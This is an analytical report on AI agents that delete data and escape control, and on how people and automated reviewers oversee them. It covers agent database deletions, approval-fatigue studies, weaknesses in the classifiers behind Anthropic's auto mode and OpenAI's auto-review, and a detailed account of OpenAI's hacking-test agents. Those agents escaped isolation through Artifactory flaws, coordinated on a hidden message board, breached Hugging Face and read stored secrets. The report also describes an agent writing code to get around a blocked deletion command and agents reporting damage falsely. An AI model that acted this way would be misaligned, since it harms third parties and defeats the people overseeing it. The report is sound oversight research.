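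Amazon's new rule is hard to assess because Amazon mentions only "mandatory peer review for production access" in its reply. It doesn't specify whether reviewers check who receives access or check each change made with it, or whether the rule treats agents differently from engineers. *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reports a separate rule at Amazon's retail business, where senior engineers must sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Both rules depend on reviewers staying attentive, which approval fatigue makes less likely.

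Software fixes can also confuse people. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a later Railway support thread, meirelon still saw the volumes, reported that deletions were failing, and kept repeating the command. The volumes were still visible because the new delay before deletion was working as intended.

### Permissions or preparation?

Railway's customers gave both explanations of the PocketOS case in the forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, where sungkhum asked what Railway would change. One reply said customers would be fine as long as they didn't leave a powerful key in a random file. Another asked for keys with narrower permissions.

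The argument for better permissions is strong because each of the four outcomes had a feasible software control that would have prevented it, whatever the people involved knew or believed. Written rules failed at both Replit and PocketOS. Removing access also prevents accidents that have not happened yet. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers on one team who had switched off approvals on machines that also held production passwords. Two of their agents deleted tables from production databases. Nothing was lost, because each table was a temporary one that the developer had just made and meant to rebuild. The company did not treat this as a security incident, since the actions were authorised and harmless, but with the same set-up and a different task, the agents could have deleted data the company needed.

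The usual remedy is least privilege, which the six cyber agencies recommend. It means giving an agent only the access it needs, but it does not prevent the agent from misusing that access. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) tested small AI models on tasks with hidden hazards, in 9,468 trials across nine database systems. Setting up permissions as vendors recommend prevented agents from dropping whole tables on most systems, but still allowed them to delete individual rows, because ordinary work requires that. These permissions reduced permanent loss on six of the eight systems where they could be tested, though the effect was clear on only two. On four systems, losses of original data, as opposed to backup copies, hardly changed.

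Narrow permissions also fail if the agent can find a more powerful password, as it could at PocketOS. Kaya and colleagues planted such a password in a database table. Agents used it in only 24 of 4,032 trials, but one model, Qwen3.5-9B, did so in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw the password. The models tested are far smaller than the ones companies use for coding, so the rates may not apply to those. Even so, somebody has to find and remove stray passwords for narrow permissions to offer much protection.

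Some companies try to block dangerous commands instead. Grigorev doubts that this works, and recalls a post about an agent that could not run a forbidden deletion command and wrote a short program to do the same thing. Kaya and colleagues also tested command filters against 22 scripted mistakes, and the filters did at least as well as least privilege in eight of nine categories. The test's design partly explains this result, because the researchers wrote the filter alongside the list of mistakes, and a script does not look for another route when blocked. For a capable agent, Grigorev's advice to remove the access altogether seems safer.

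The argument for preparation starts from the fact that, in four cases, the agent could reach more than the people responsible for it believed. SaaStr did not know that its test database was the live one. Crane's team misjudged what its token could do, and Grigorev was wrong about where his state file was and what would happen to his backups. At Amazon, an engineer had more permissions than the company expected.

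More training would not have given Grigorev the fact he lacked that evening, because it was about his own system. He already teaches Terraform and has said that he could change that set-up if someone woke him in the night. He needed to look the fact up himself, since he was running the project alone. He has also chosen to keep some of the risk by still running both projects in one AWS account, because fully separating them seemed too much work for one person.

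Permission design explains the deletions better, since a control at that stage would have prevented them despite all of these mistaken beliefs. It explains much less well why every customer got their data back.

### Backups and the people who restore them

Kaya and colleagues observe that a layer the agent could not reach saved the data in the Replit, Terraform and PocketOS cases. None of the three customers had set up that layer themselves. Replit provided the rollback, while Railway and AWS held copies that their customers could not see.

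Even a minimal backup can be enough to recover lost data. Kaya and colleagues applied their scripted mistakes to four database systems with the minimum backup their vendors recommend, and recovered every protected row. But in 215 of the 392 agent trials that permanently lost data, the only loss was a backup copy of the orders table, which was stored next to the original and within the agent's reach. One task had told the agent to remove everything that was not on a list, and the copy was not on it.

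A backup can also fail through no fault of an agent. When the Swedish broadcaster lost the finished season of a television show, its backup system also failed, and its editors had to cut the whole season again from raw footage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. In 2024, Google Cloud accidentally deleted an Australian investment fund's systems, though nobody has linked that accident to an AI agent. Google's copies in other regions did not prevent the loss, but the fund had kept a backup with another company, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024).

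The only way to find out whether a backup works is to restore it, which Grigorev admits he had never fully done. He now has a program that builds a fresh database from the latest backup every night and checks that it can read the data. With this software control, nobody has to remember to run the test, but someone still has to notice if it fails.

After a deletion, people also need an account of it that does not come from the agent. In at least 20% of the trials in which agents caused damage, Kaya and colleagues found no usable report of the damage, mostly because the agent had run out of turns. At least 4% of the reports agents wrote missed the change or denied it. Lemkin could have lost his data permanently by believing a false message from the agent.

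To recover the data, somebody also has to reach the right person at the hosting company. Crane got his data back after he reached a chief executive, following a post that millions of people saw. Grigorev could not file a technical request until he had paid for better support, which he could have arranged before the deletion.

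## Can people catch a bad action by approving or watching an agent's work?

In the four deletions, apparently only Grigorev knew about the harmful command before it ran, and he allowed it. An obvious remedy is to make agents ask for approval before acting, or to have somebody watch them work. Both depend on a person recognising a dangerous action among many harmless ones. Most people do this badly, and how badly depends on what they can see, how often dangerous actions occur and whether they are looking for them.

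### What a permission prompt shows

In most commercial agents, the approval prompt shows the raw command on a single line, and the user has to work out what it would do, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example "python3 setup.py", which looks like a routine step but runs whatever code the file contains. Of the 290 problem reports in that study, 105 involved a failure of user review. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave them too little information.

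Even a user who understands the command may not know the fact needed to judge it, as with "make test". *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The user has approved this recipient and the file name is unremarkable, but the agent has filled the file with the raw invoice data. To refuse, the user would have to remember the restriction and know where the file's contents came from.

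Hossain and colleagues tested how much a better prompt helps. They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, to approve or refuse. People who saw a short description of the action, as in a conventional prompt, approved 55% of the unsafe requests. This fell to 43% when the prompt gave the exact details of the action, and to 33% when it also showed the user's original restriction and a full log of earlier steps. A fourth version contained the same facts as the log but stated their combined consequence in one sentence ("The attachment was built from raw invoice rows"), and people approved 24%. Most of the improvement came from the added information. The last drop, from 33% to 24%, could be chance.

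The better prompts took longer to read. The median decision took 16 seconds with the conventional prompt and 33 with the consequence view. At those speeds, 1,000 requests would take about four and a half hours with the conventional prompt and more than nine with the consequence view.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention when a person must approve many requests, almost all of them harmless. The figure people usually quote for it is the share of prompts that users approve, which was 93% in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and 97% in its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

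Neither figure proves much about whether people catch bad actions, because even a perfect overseer would approve 99.8% of requests if two in 1,000 were dangerous. The more important figure is how many of the dangerous requests people approve, and measuring that requires knowing which requests were dangerous.

Anthropic ran an experiment to test whether people catch a dangerous command when an agent asks them to approve it. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they believed was a coding study, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue would produce this drop, but people who click quickly also get through more prompts, which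 may explain part of it. The testers had no project of their own to lose, so real users may be more careful. Anthropic published the result to justify replacing the prompts, and it benefits commercially when its agent can work without interruption.

Many users turn off some or all permission prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point bypassed all permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. New users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions do so in over 40%, according to an earlier Anthropic study reported by The Decoder. The experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to be moving from approving each step to stepping in when something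 looks wrong.

Developers who approve agents' actions without close review don't seem to lack general diligence or awareness of the risks. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said that they often approve at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully review most or all of the code that the agent writes, the share was 61%. The habit was more common among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents than among those who did not (70% against 43%), and the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much they used agents. It was also more common among developers of safety-critical systems than among others. The sample is not representative, and the developers were describing their own habits.

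### What overseers catch

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 60% of the seven. That figure depends somewhat on what counts as going too far. Most people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and many may have been glad it did. Excluding that call, the group blocked 68%.

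Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. The participants fixed 28 of these 71 defects. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent almost twice as long on the tasks where they found the defect. A visible failure made them more alert, but apparently not for long. They caught half of the hidden defects in the task right after the failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between.

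In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 participants did ordinary jobs, such as choosing between job applicants, with agents that the researchers had manipulated, for example through a hidden note in a CV. The researchers did not ask participants to approve or check anything, but afterwards asked whether anything had seemed unusual. Only 8.6% of those who had seen just an opening disclaimer thought so. An alert that interrupted the work at the suspicious moment raised this to 25%. Technical experts did no better than other people.

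| Study | What people did | How common the problem was | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Approved a coding agent's commands | One prompt per session | 14% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Approved office tasks | 6 of 12 requests | 45% to 76%, depending on the prompt |
| Yan | Approved a personal assistant's actions | 7 of 18 actions | 60% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Checked a coding agent's work | 2 of 6 tasks | 39% |
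| Li and colleagues | Used an agent for a job | Every task | 9% to 25%, depending on the warning |

The studies differ too much to rank the methods by these percentages. But among the three studies in which people approved actions, they did far worse in the one where danger was rare, as it is in real work. People can also miss danger that is frequent. In the study by Li and colleagues, the agents were compromised every time, and hardly anyone noticed, because nobody had given them a reason to look.

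### Hits, misses and false alarms

An overseer may approve a dangerous request because it looks the same as a harmless one, or because they have a suspicion but not a strong enough one to refuse. Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, separates the two. Refusing a dangerous request is a hit, and approving it is a miss. Refusing a harmless request is a false alarm. The ability to tell requests apart is called sensitivity, and the theory estimates it as

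d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 means guessing. The second quantity is the threshold, which is how much evidence a person wants before refusing. Somebody who refuses everything has a hit rate of 100% and no sensitivity at all.

In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people who saw the conventional prompt had a hit rate of 45% and a false-alarm rate of 8%, which gives a d′ (a measure of how well they told the requests apart) of about 1.3. With the consequence view, the rates were 76% and 14%, and d′ was about 1.8. These values are rough because they pool 20 people in each group. The consequence view made people better at telling the requests apart and also more willing to refuse. A general warning to be careful gives people no new information about a request,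 so it can do little more than lower their threshold for refusing, which adds false alarms along with hits.

The threshold also moves when danger is rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools among other objects in cluttered images, a task a little like screening luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. This is the low-prevalence effect, in which people who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and become more willing to answer that nothing is there.

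Haste may cause some of these misses. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that the effect largely disappeared when people could correct their previous answer, though later experiments with images more like real luggage still found many misses. If haste is part of the problem, giving overseers a short time to withdraw an approval before the agent acts should help. Another remedy is to plant dangerous test cases among the real requests, so that overseers see danger more often.

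Suppose a team's agents make 1,000 requests a week, and two of them are dangerous. If the overseer misses 30% of dangerous requests, the chance of catching both is 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, so the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.7² = 51%.

With a miss rate of 7%, it would be 1 − 0.93², or about 14%. Over a year, the first overseer would approve about 31 dangerous actions and the second about seven.

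The calculation assumes that the laboratory miss rates carry over to approvals. But judging a command is a different task from finding a tool in a picture, and two in 1,000 is rarer than anything Wolfe and colleagues tested. The calculation also treats the two misses as independent, though a tired overseer may well miss both. Anthropic's experiment is closer to the real task and found a much higher miss rate, 86%. At that rate, at least one dangerous request would get through in 98% of weeks.

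False alarms partly explain why the threshold drifts. An overseer who wrongly refuses 1% of the harmless requests makes ten mistaken refusals a week and only one or two correct ones. Each mistake holds up somebody's work, and the overseer hears about it, whereas approving without reading has no consequences in most weeks.

### Watching instead of approving

An overseer who watches the agent and steps in only when something looks wrong doesn't have to approve each action. But people are also bad at watching for rare events. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved around a dial in small regular steps and press a key whenever it made a double step. In two-hour sessions, they began to miss noticeably more double steps within the first half hour. Many later experiments have found the same decline in vigilance, though its size depends on the task.

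Developers vary in how closely they watch their agents. Those interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely monitored their agents in real time and noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. More had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task (65%) than because it was about to run a risky or destructive command (34%).

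A person assigned to watch an automated system can fail to notice danger in time to intervene. On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed an operator to sit behind the wheel, watch the road and take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reported in 2019 that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her, but its software repeatedly reclassified her and never correctly predicted her path. The operator had spent about a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less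 severe.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but also called it a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works. Uber had done too little to help its operators counter this. It rarely reviewed the recordings from the cameras in its cars, and in the autumn before the crash it had cut the crew of each car from two operators to one. The NTSB found that this cut put more demands on the remaining operator and removed a layer of safety. When Uber resumed testing, it put two people in each car again. Nobody can know whether a second operator would have seen Herzberg, but an operator is less likely to watch television with a colleague in the next seat.

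Software could have prevented the death too. The car was a Volvo with automatic emergency braking, which Uber had switched off while its own system was driving. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations, so by the test used here, the outcome depended jointly on people and software.

In the second case, the user was paying attention, but that didn't help. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to her email. She told it to suggest what to delete and to confirm before acting. Yan recounts that it began deleting messages and did not stop when told to. Yue wrote on X that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on. The set-up had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and she thought the agent had lost her instruction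 when it summarised the long session.

The operator in Tempe had a working brake but wasn't watching the road, whereas Yue was watching her agent but the only working way to stop it was in another room. Her messages were requests to the model, like the instruction it had already lost. An email account that didn't let the agent delete anything would have protected her, and so would a stop button on her phone that shut down the program itself.

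Wang, Zhu and colleagues found more cases in which people stopped supervising a system while it was still performing as expected. People have good reason to relax when nothing goes wrong for a long time, as with an agent that fails once a month.

### Should software approve the routine actions?

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, thinks that if people approve nearly everything, software might as well do the approving, and may do it better. Brandwine compares overseers to hospital staff who jump at every alarm on their first day and later stop responding. Brandwine says people who repeatedly approve agents' actions do a good job at first, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job" (quoted in Hembree, 2026, *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*). Hembree points out that Amazon sells services for running agents, which are worth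 less if a person has to approve each step.

Brandwine's argument is in slight tension with the peer review that Amazon introduced after the Kiro outage. The two are compatible if colleagues review only a few important decisions, but not if engineers have to review each other's agents all day.

The two largest makers of coding agents have already moved routine approvals to software. Anthropic's auto mode allows harmless kinds of action, such as reading files or editing them within the project, and passes the rest to a classifier. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to allow an action. A fast filter first flags 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower stage then reconsiders everything the filter flagged, which cuts the false alarms to 0.4% but raises the misses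 to 17%. Setting a classifier's threshold also means trading misses against false alarms, and Anthropic accepted more misses so that users would be interrupted less.

OpenAI's auto-review for Codex uses a second AI agent to review actions that would go outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. Under manual approval, the user would have had to answer the other 720. The second agent reviewed them instead and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

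Both companies have published error rates. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack auto mode, and then fixed some of the weaknesses Apollo found. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes the most critical test, which used requests that didn't make clear how much the user had authorised.

| Reviewer | Test | Dangerous actions missed |
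|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | The clearly dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Auto mode | 52 real actions in which the agent overstepped | 17% |
| Auto mode | Apollo's artificial attacks, after the fixes | 7% |
| Auto-review | Artificial cases of an agent overstepping | 10% |
| Auto mode | 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios | 81% |

The 17% miss rate is probably the best guide to ordinary use because it comes from real sessions, but it is based on about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. If an agent makes two dangerous requests a week, a 17% miss rate gives a 31% chance that at least one gets through in a given week. That chance would be lower with an overseer who misses 7%, and much higher with the testers who missed 86%.

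The 81% result shows where automated review is weakest. Many of the risky changes in that test never reached the classifier, because the agent made them by editing files inside the project. Machine Heart cites Anthropic's older 93% figure, so the test probably predates the latest improvements. But Anthropic reports a similar weakness in its own data. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. For instance, it might treat a request to "clean up" some work as permission to overwrite its history on a shared server.

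Automated review can also miss the problem in the "make test" example. Anthropic doesn't show the classifier the contents of files the agent reads, to protect it from malicious text. If only the project's documentation mentions that the tests use the live database, the classifier is no more likely to detect the problem than a hurried developer is.

Even so, a typical user who clicks through prompts looks like a poor alternative. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed. Those six were just 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, compared with nearly 14% if the two had failed independently. Having a person approve every command as well would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

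Neither company claims to have replaced a careful expert. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Trębacz and colleagues warn that auto-review does not guarantee security. Testers who tried to mislead it found ways to do so, and it never examines what happens inside the sandbox.

### What is left for people to do

Some decisions depend on what the user wants, which only the user knows. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it proposes, but only 3% of its individual permission requests. This shows that they read the plans, but not that they notice more dangers in them, because they often reject a plan when they would rather do something else. A plan also comes up once per task instead of dozens of times, and it is about the user's own goals. However, the agent may not follow the plan, and Mitchell and colleagues cite a finding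 that experienced developers treat it as a faithful guide to what the agent will do.

People could also answer only the few requests that an automated reviewer is unsure about, which in theory is a much better job than approving everything. If two in 1,000 requests were dangerous, the classifier would flag about four harmless requests and one or two dangerous ones, based on the error rates Anthropic measured on real actions. Almost a third of the requests that reached a person would be dangerous, so the low-prevalence effect should be much weaker.

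In one group in Yan's study, a model reviewed the assistant's actions and passed ten of the 18 on to the user, including all seven that went too far. Users still approved those seven 46% of the time. A person who comes after an automated reviewer can correct its false alarms, but can do nothing about its misses and may approve actions it was right to flag. For the worst actions, it may be safer not to let the user override the reviewer at all. Anthropic has moved in this direction by designing auto mode never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

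People can also set rules beforehand, when they have time to think. Yan tested this with a third group, who wrote a standing rule for each of four kinds of action: allow it, never do it, or ask me. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the assistant was at work. They then approved two thirds of the excessive actions it asked about, and blocked only about 40% of all such actions. They saw fewer prompts than the group that approved every action, so fewer prompts alone did not make them more careful. They may have felt that writing the rules had already taken care of safety. Company-wide rules from a security team might work better, because that team can test them and doesn't have to finish the user's task.

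Brandwine wants people to remain responsible for what their agents do even when nobody approves the individual steps. At Amazon, each agent has its own identity, and the logs record which agent acted and on whose behalf. This gives people a reason to think before they start an agent, but it doesn't stop an action already under way.

Somebody also has to look for the reviewer's mistakes. When the reviewer wrongly allows a dangerous action, the overseer gets no prompt or alert and learns of the action only if it does visible damage or somebody reads the logs. Only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they log or audit what their agents do.

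## How did responders' decisions shape the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident?

Before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI staff had noticed odd behaviour in May, investigated an alert in June and shut down a compromised service in early July. Each time, the agents' work continued or soon resumed.

Almost everything outsiders know about these decisions comes from OpenAI. In its technical report of August 26, OpenAI writes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post from the same day, says they "should have". METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's response. More may come out through state attorneys general. Alabama's has subpoenaed OpenAI, and others have asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*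 (2026).

### A hacking test with some safeguards off

OpenAI was testing the agents internally on ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. It had left off some of the safeguards that protect its products because it wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability. A research prototype that the company never intended to release was responsible for most of the activity. GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out the same month, played a smaller part.

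OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without internet access. The agents got past this isolation by exploiting flaws in Artifactory, a shared service that supplied them with software packages. Some of these flaws were previously unknown. The agents also used Artifactory as a message board, and two groups of OpenAI staff saw the messages before anyone understood what they meant.

Many of the agents on the board had tasks they could not solve. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Tasks from this group made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. Whoever prepared the test could have removed the unsolved tasks, although a test of maximum ability needs some tasks that current models fail.

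### The warnings in May and June

In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI has not said which team this was, whom it told or whether it could have stopped the training runs involved.

It is hard to say what stopping them would have changed. The prototype was still in training. OpenAI later found that during a run that contributed to the prototype, agents probed their surroundings and contacted each other without permission more and more often. Training sometimes rewarded the probing. If someone had halted the run in May and closed the routes, the finished model might have been less inclined to look for them. That is a guess, and OpenAI claims only that the training may have contributed.

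The next warning was much more specific. On June 27, a cybersecurity monitoring tool alerted staff that something was scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

OpenAI has not explained this advice. One possible reason is that agents in a hacking test do things that look like hacking, and halting the test every time would annoy colleagues and prevent the test from producing results. The staff also did not know that agents had obtained administrator rights over Artifactory the day before. Responders found the evidence of this only on July 5.

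However, the responders already knew this case was abnormal because the agents were communicating and moving through the network, which their isolation was supposed to prevent. They had detected the problem and still chose not to act, so better detection would not have helped. Singh's worry about Challenger also applies here, since anyone who has accepted a message board between agents that are supposed to be isolated will find it less alarming the next time.

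It is also unclear who could have stopped the run. The on-call staff "advised", which suggests that somebody else had the final say, but OpenAI does not name a person or team. Stopping the run would probably have prevented the outage a week later. It would not by itself have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents responsible belonged to a later batch. To prevent that attack, the stop would have had to prompt an investigation that led to a longer halt.

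### The outage and the restart

Late on July 4, the agents overloaded Artifactory and it went down. The next day, responders trying to restore it found an administrator account that no employee had created and other signs that someone had taken over the service. They took it offline, kept a copy of its contents, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw that had given the agents their administrator rights. A rebuilt version was running less than six hours after they opened a security incident. On July 6, OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory.

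The technical repair was quick and competent. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7. By 00:06 UTC on July 8, agents were on the internet again through a different flaw.

The leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although others in the company had information that might have changed the decision. One team had seen the board in May, and the responders of June 27 had identified it by name or something close to it. A patch would have seemed enough to anyone who thought that agents had broken one service through one flaw. Knowing that agents had been looking for ways out since May, and telling each other what they found, would have given the leaders reason to expect another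 attempt. The rebuild wiped the message board as a side effect, so the live system no longer showed the problem.

OpenAI's decision to restart the evaluations was the most consequential in the sequence. METR found that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the ExploitGym experiments that began on July 8, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Without those experiments, the attack would not have happened. OpenAI was also under less time pressure than Railway or PocketOS, since no customers were waiting for the evaluations to resume. It has not said who approved the restart.

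A longer pause would have helped only if staff had used it to change the set-up. Otherwise, it would just have delayed the attack. They could have removed Artifactory from the test environment, as they did on July 20, or switched on monitors that read the agents' reasoning. OpenAI already had such monitors but did not run them on these evaluations. It says they would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach.

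### How Hugging Face found and stopped the intrusion

The agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on Saturday, July 11. By Monday they had reached 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's staff did not know that the attacker came from another company's test.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026), the company found the intrusion through several signals linked by the language-model system it uses to sort security alerts. Staff closed the entry points, removed the agents' access, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. They also called in outside forensic specialists and told law enforcement.

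Hugging Face was slow to detect the attack. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* summarises a longer report that Hugging Face published on July 27. Several security tools had produced signals during the attack, but the alerts kept too low a severity rating, and nobody connected them in time. The agents' last action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday, about 46 hours after they first ran code on the servers. The security team had already cut off their network access by then. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages somebody within minutes, "any day of the week". The phrase hints that weekend coverage had been weak, though the company has not said how long any alert waited.

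It is also uncertain how much of the attack the staff cut short. By the morning of July 12, many of the agents' runs had already ended, including those of all the main coordinators METR identified. Activity fell sharply, from 7,677 actions on Saturday to 3,892 on Sunday and 1,130 on Monday, by Hugging Face's count. But the remaining agents were still copying source code early on Monday, so cutting them off was still useful.

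According to SANS, which trains security professionals, Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because staff could not tell leftover test code from real hidden malware. To work out what had happened, they had to go through more than 17,000 recorded actions. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that they first tried two of Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work because the material looked like an attack. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on their own machines. It did in hours what would normally have taken days. Hugging Face now advises other companies to choose and test such a model before they need it.

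### The alert on July 19

On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the intruder had taken any of OpenAI's data.

The alert that led responders to discover what had happened came two days later, at 12:03 UTC on Sunday, July 19, which was 5:03 a.m. in San Francisco. Agents were now breaking into OpenAI's own research systems, and a monitoring tool had flagged unusual use of Artifactory's credentials. The alert was unrelated to Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 UTC, five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself, and gained administrator control of a research cluster. By July 20, OpenAI had blocked all new ExploitGym runs.

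On the same day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own break-in, which was how OpenAI learned that it was responsible for the break-in (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation, so somebody would probably have made the connection soon anyway.

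Stopping the runs sooner on July 19 would have limited the damage to OpenAI, but it could not have helped Hugging Face, because the attack there had ended six days earlier.

By OpenAI's dates, all three alerts came on weekends (Saturday, June 27; Sunday, July 5; and Sunday, July 19). OpenAI has not published how many people were on duty or how experienced they were, so outsiders cannot tell whether a fully staffed weekday team would have decided differently on June 27 or stopped the runs in less than five and a half hours on July 19.

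### Did people or software decide the outcome?

The outcome arguably depended on software rather than on responders' decisions. OpenAI and JFrog did not know about the flaws that let the agents out after the restart, so no responder could have fixed them. When staff closed one route, the agents found another within about two days. Responders who rely on patching will always lag behind agents that can search for new flaws continuously.

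A control does not have to target a particular flaw, though. On July 20, OpenAI cut off all outgoing network access from its research workloads, which would have worked whatever the agents had discovered. OpenAI probably could have done this before the attack. ExploitGym would have had to run without Artifactory, but OpenAI could presumably have supplied the necessary packages in advance, with some inconvenience.

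People also had two weeks to act between the alert on June 27 and the first code that agents ran on Hugging Face's servers, compared with nine seconds at PocketOS. Keeping the evaluations off after July 5, until somebody had tested the isolation as a whole, would have prevented the breach. Whether the restart was a mistake is harder to judge because it depends on what the person deciding knew at the time. The leaders who dealt with the outage lacked the most important fact, and a restart may have seemed reasonable to them. If so, the mistake lies with the company's reporting routes because, in Leveson's terms, what their colleagues knew did not flow back up to them.

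Both the software controls and the responders' decisions contributed to the outcome, since either tighter isolation or a longer halt would have been enough to prevent it. The two kinds of protection were even more closely linked between the restart and July 13, when OpenAI's responders had nothing to decide because they had received no alert about the agents' activity.

At Hugging Face, the agents used flaws that the company did not know about, but a configuration error had also given one shared account control over several clusters. Either narrower permissions or a responder who saw the combined signals on Saturday would have contained the damage.

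### A similar incident at the UK AI Security Institute

One week after OpenAI's disclosure, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

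AISI staff had given these agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking, so the agents did not have to escape from anything. AISI had judged this risk acceptable with earlier models and admits that it did not revisit the judgment quickly enough as models improved.

The unauthorised actions began on July 25, but nobody at AISI noticed until the morning of July 28, when general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. The team running the evaluation started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed malicious code to a real software project. AISI ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

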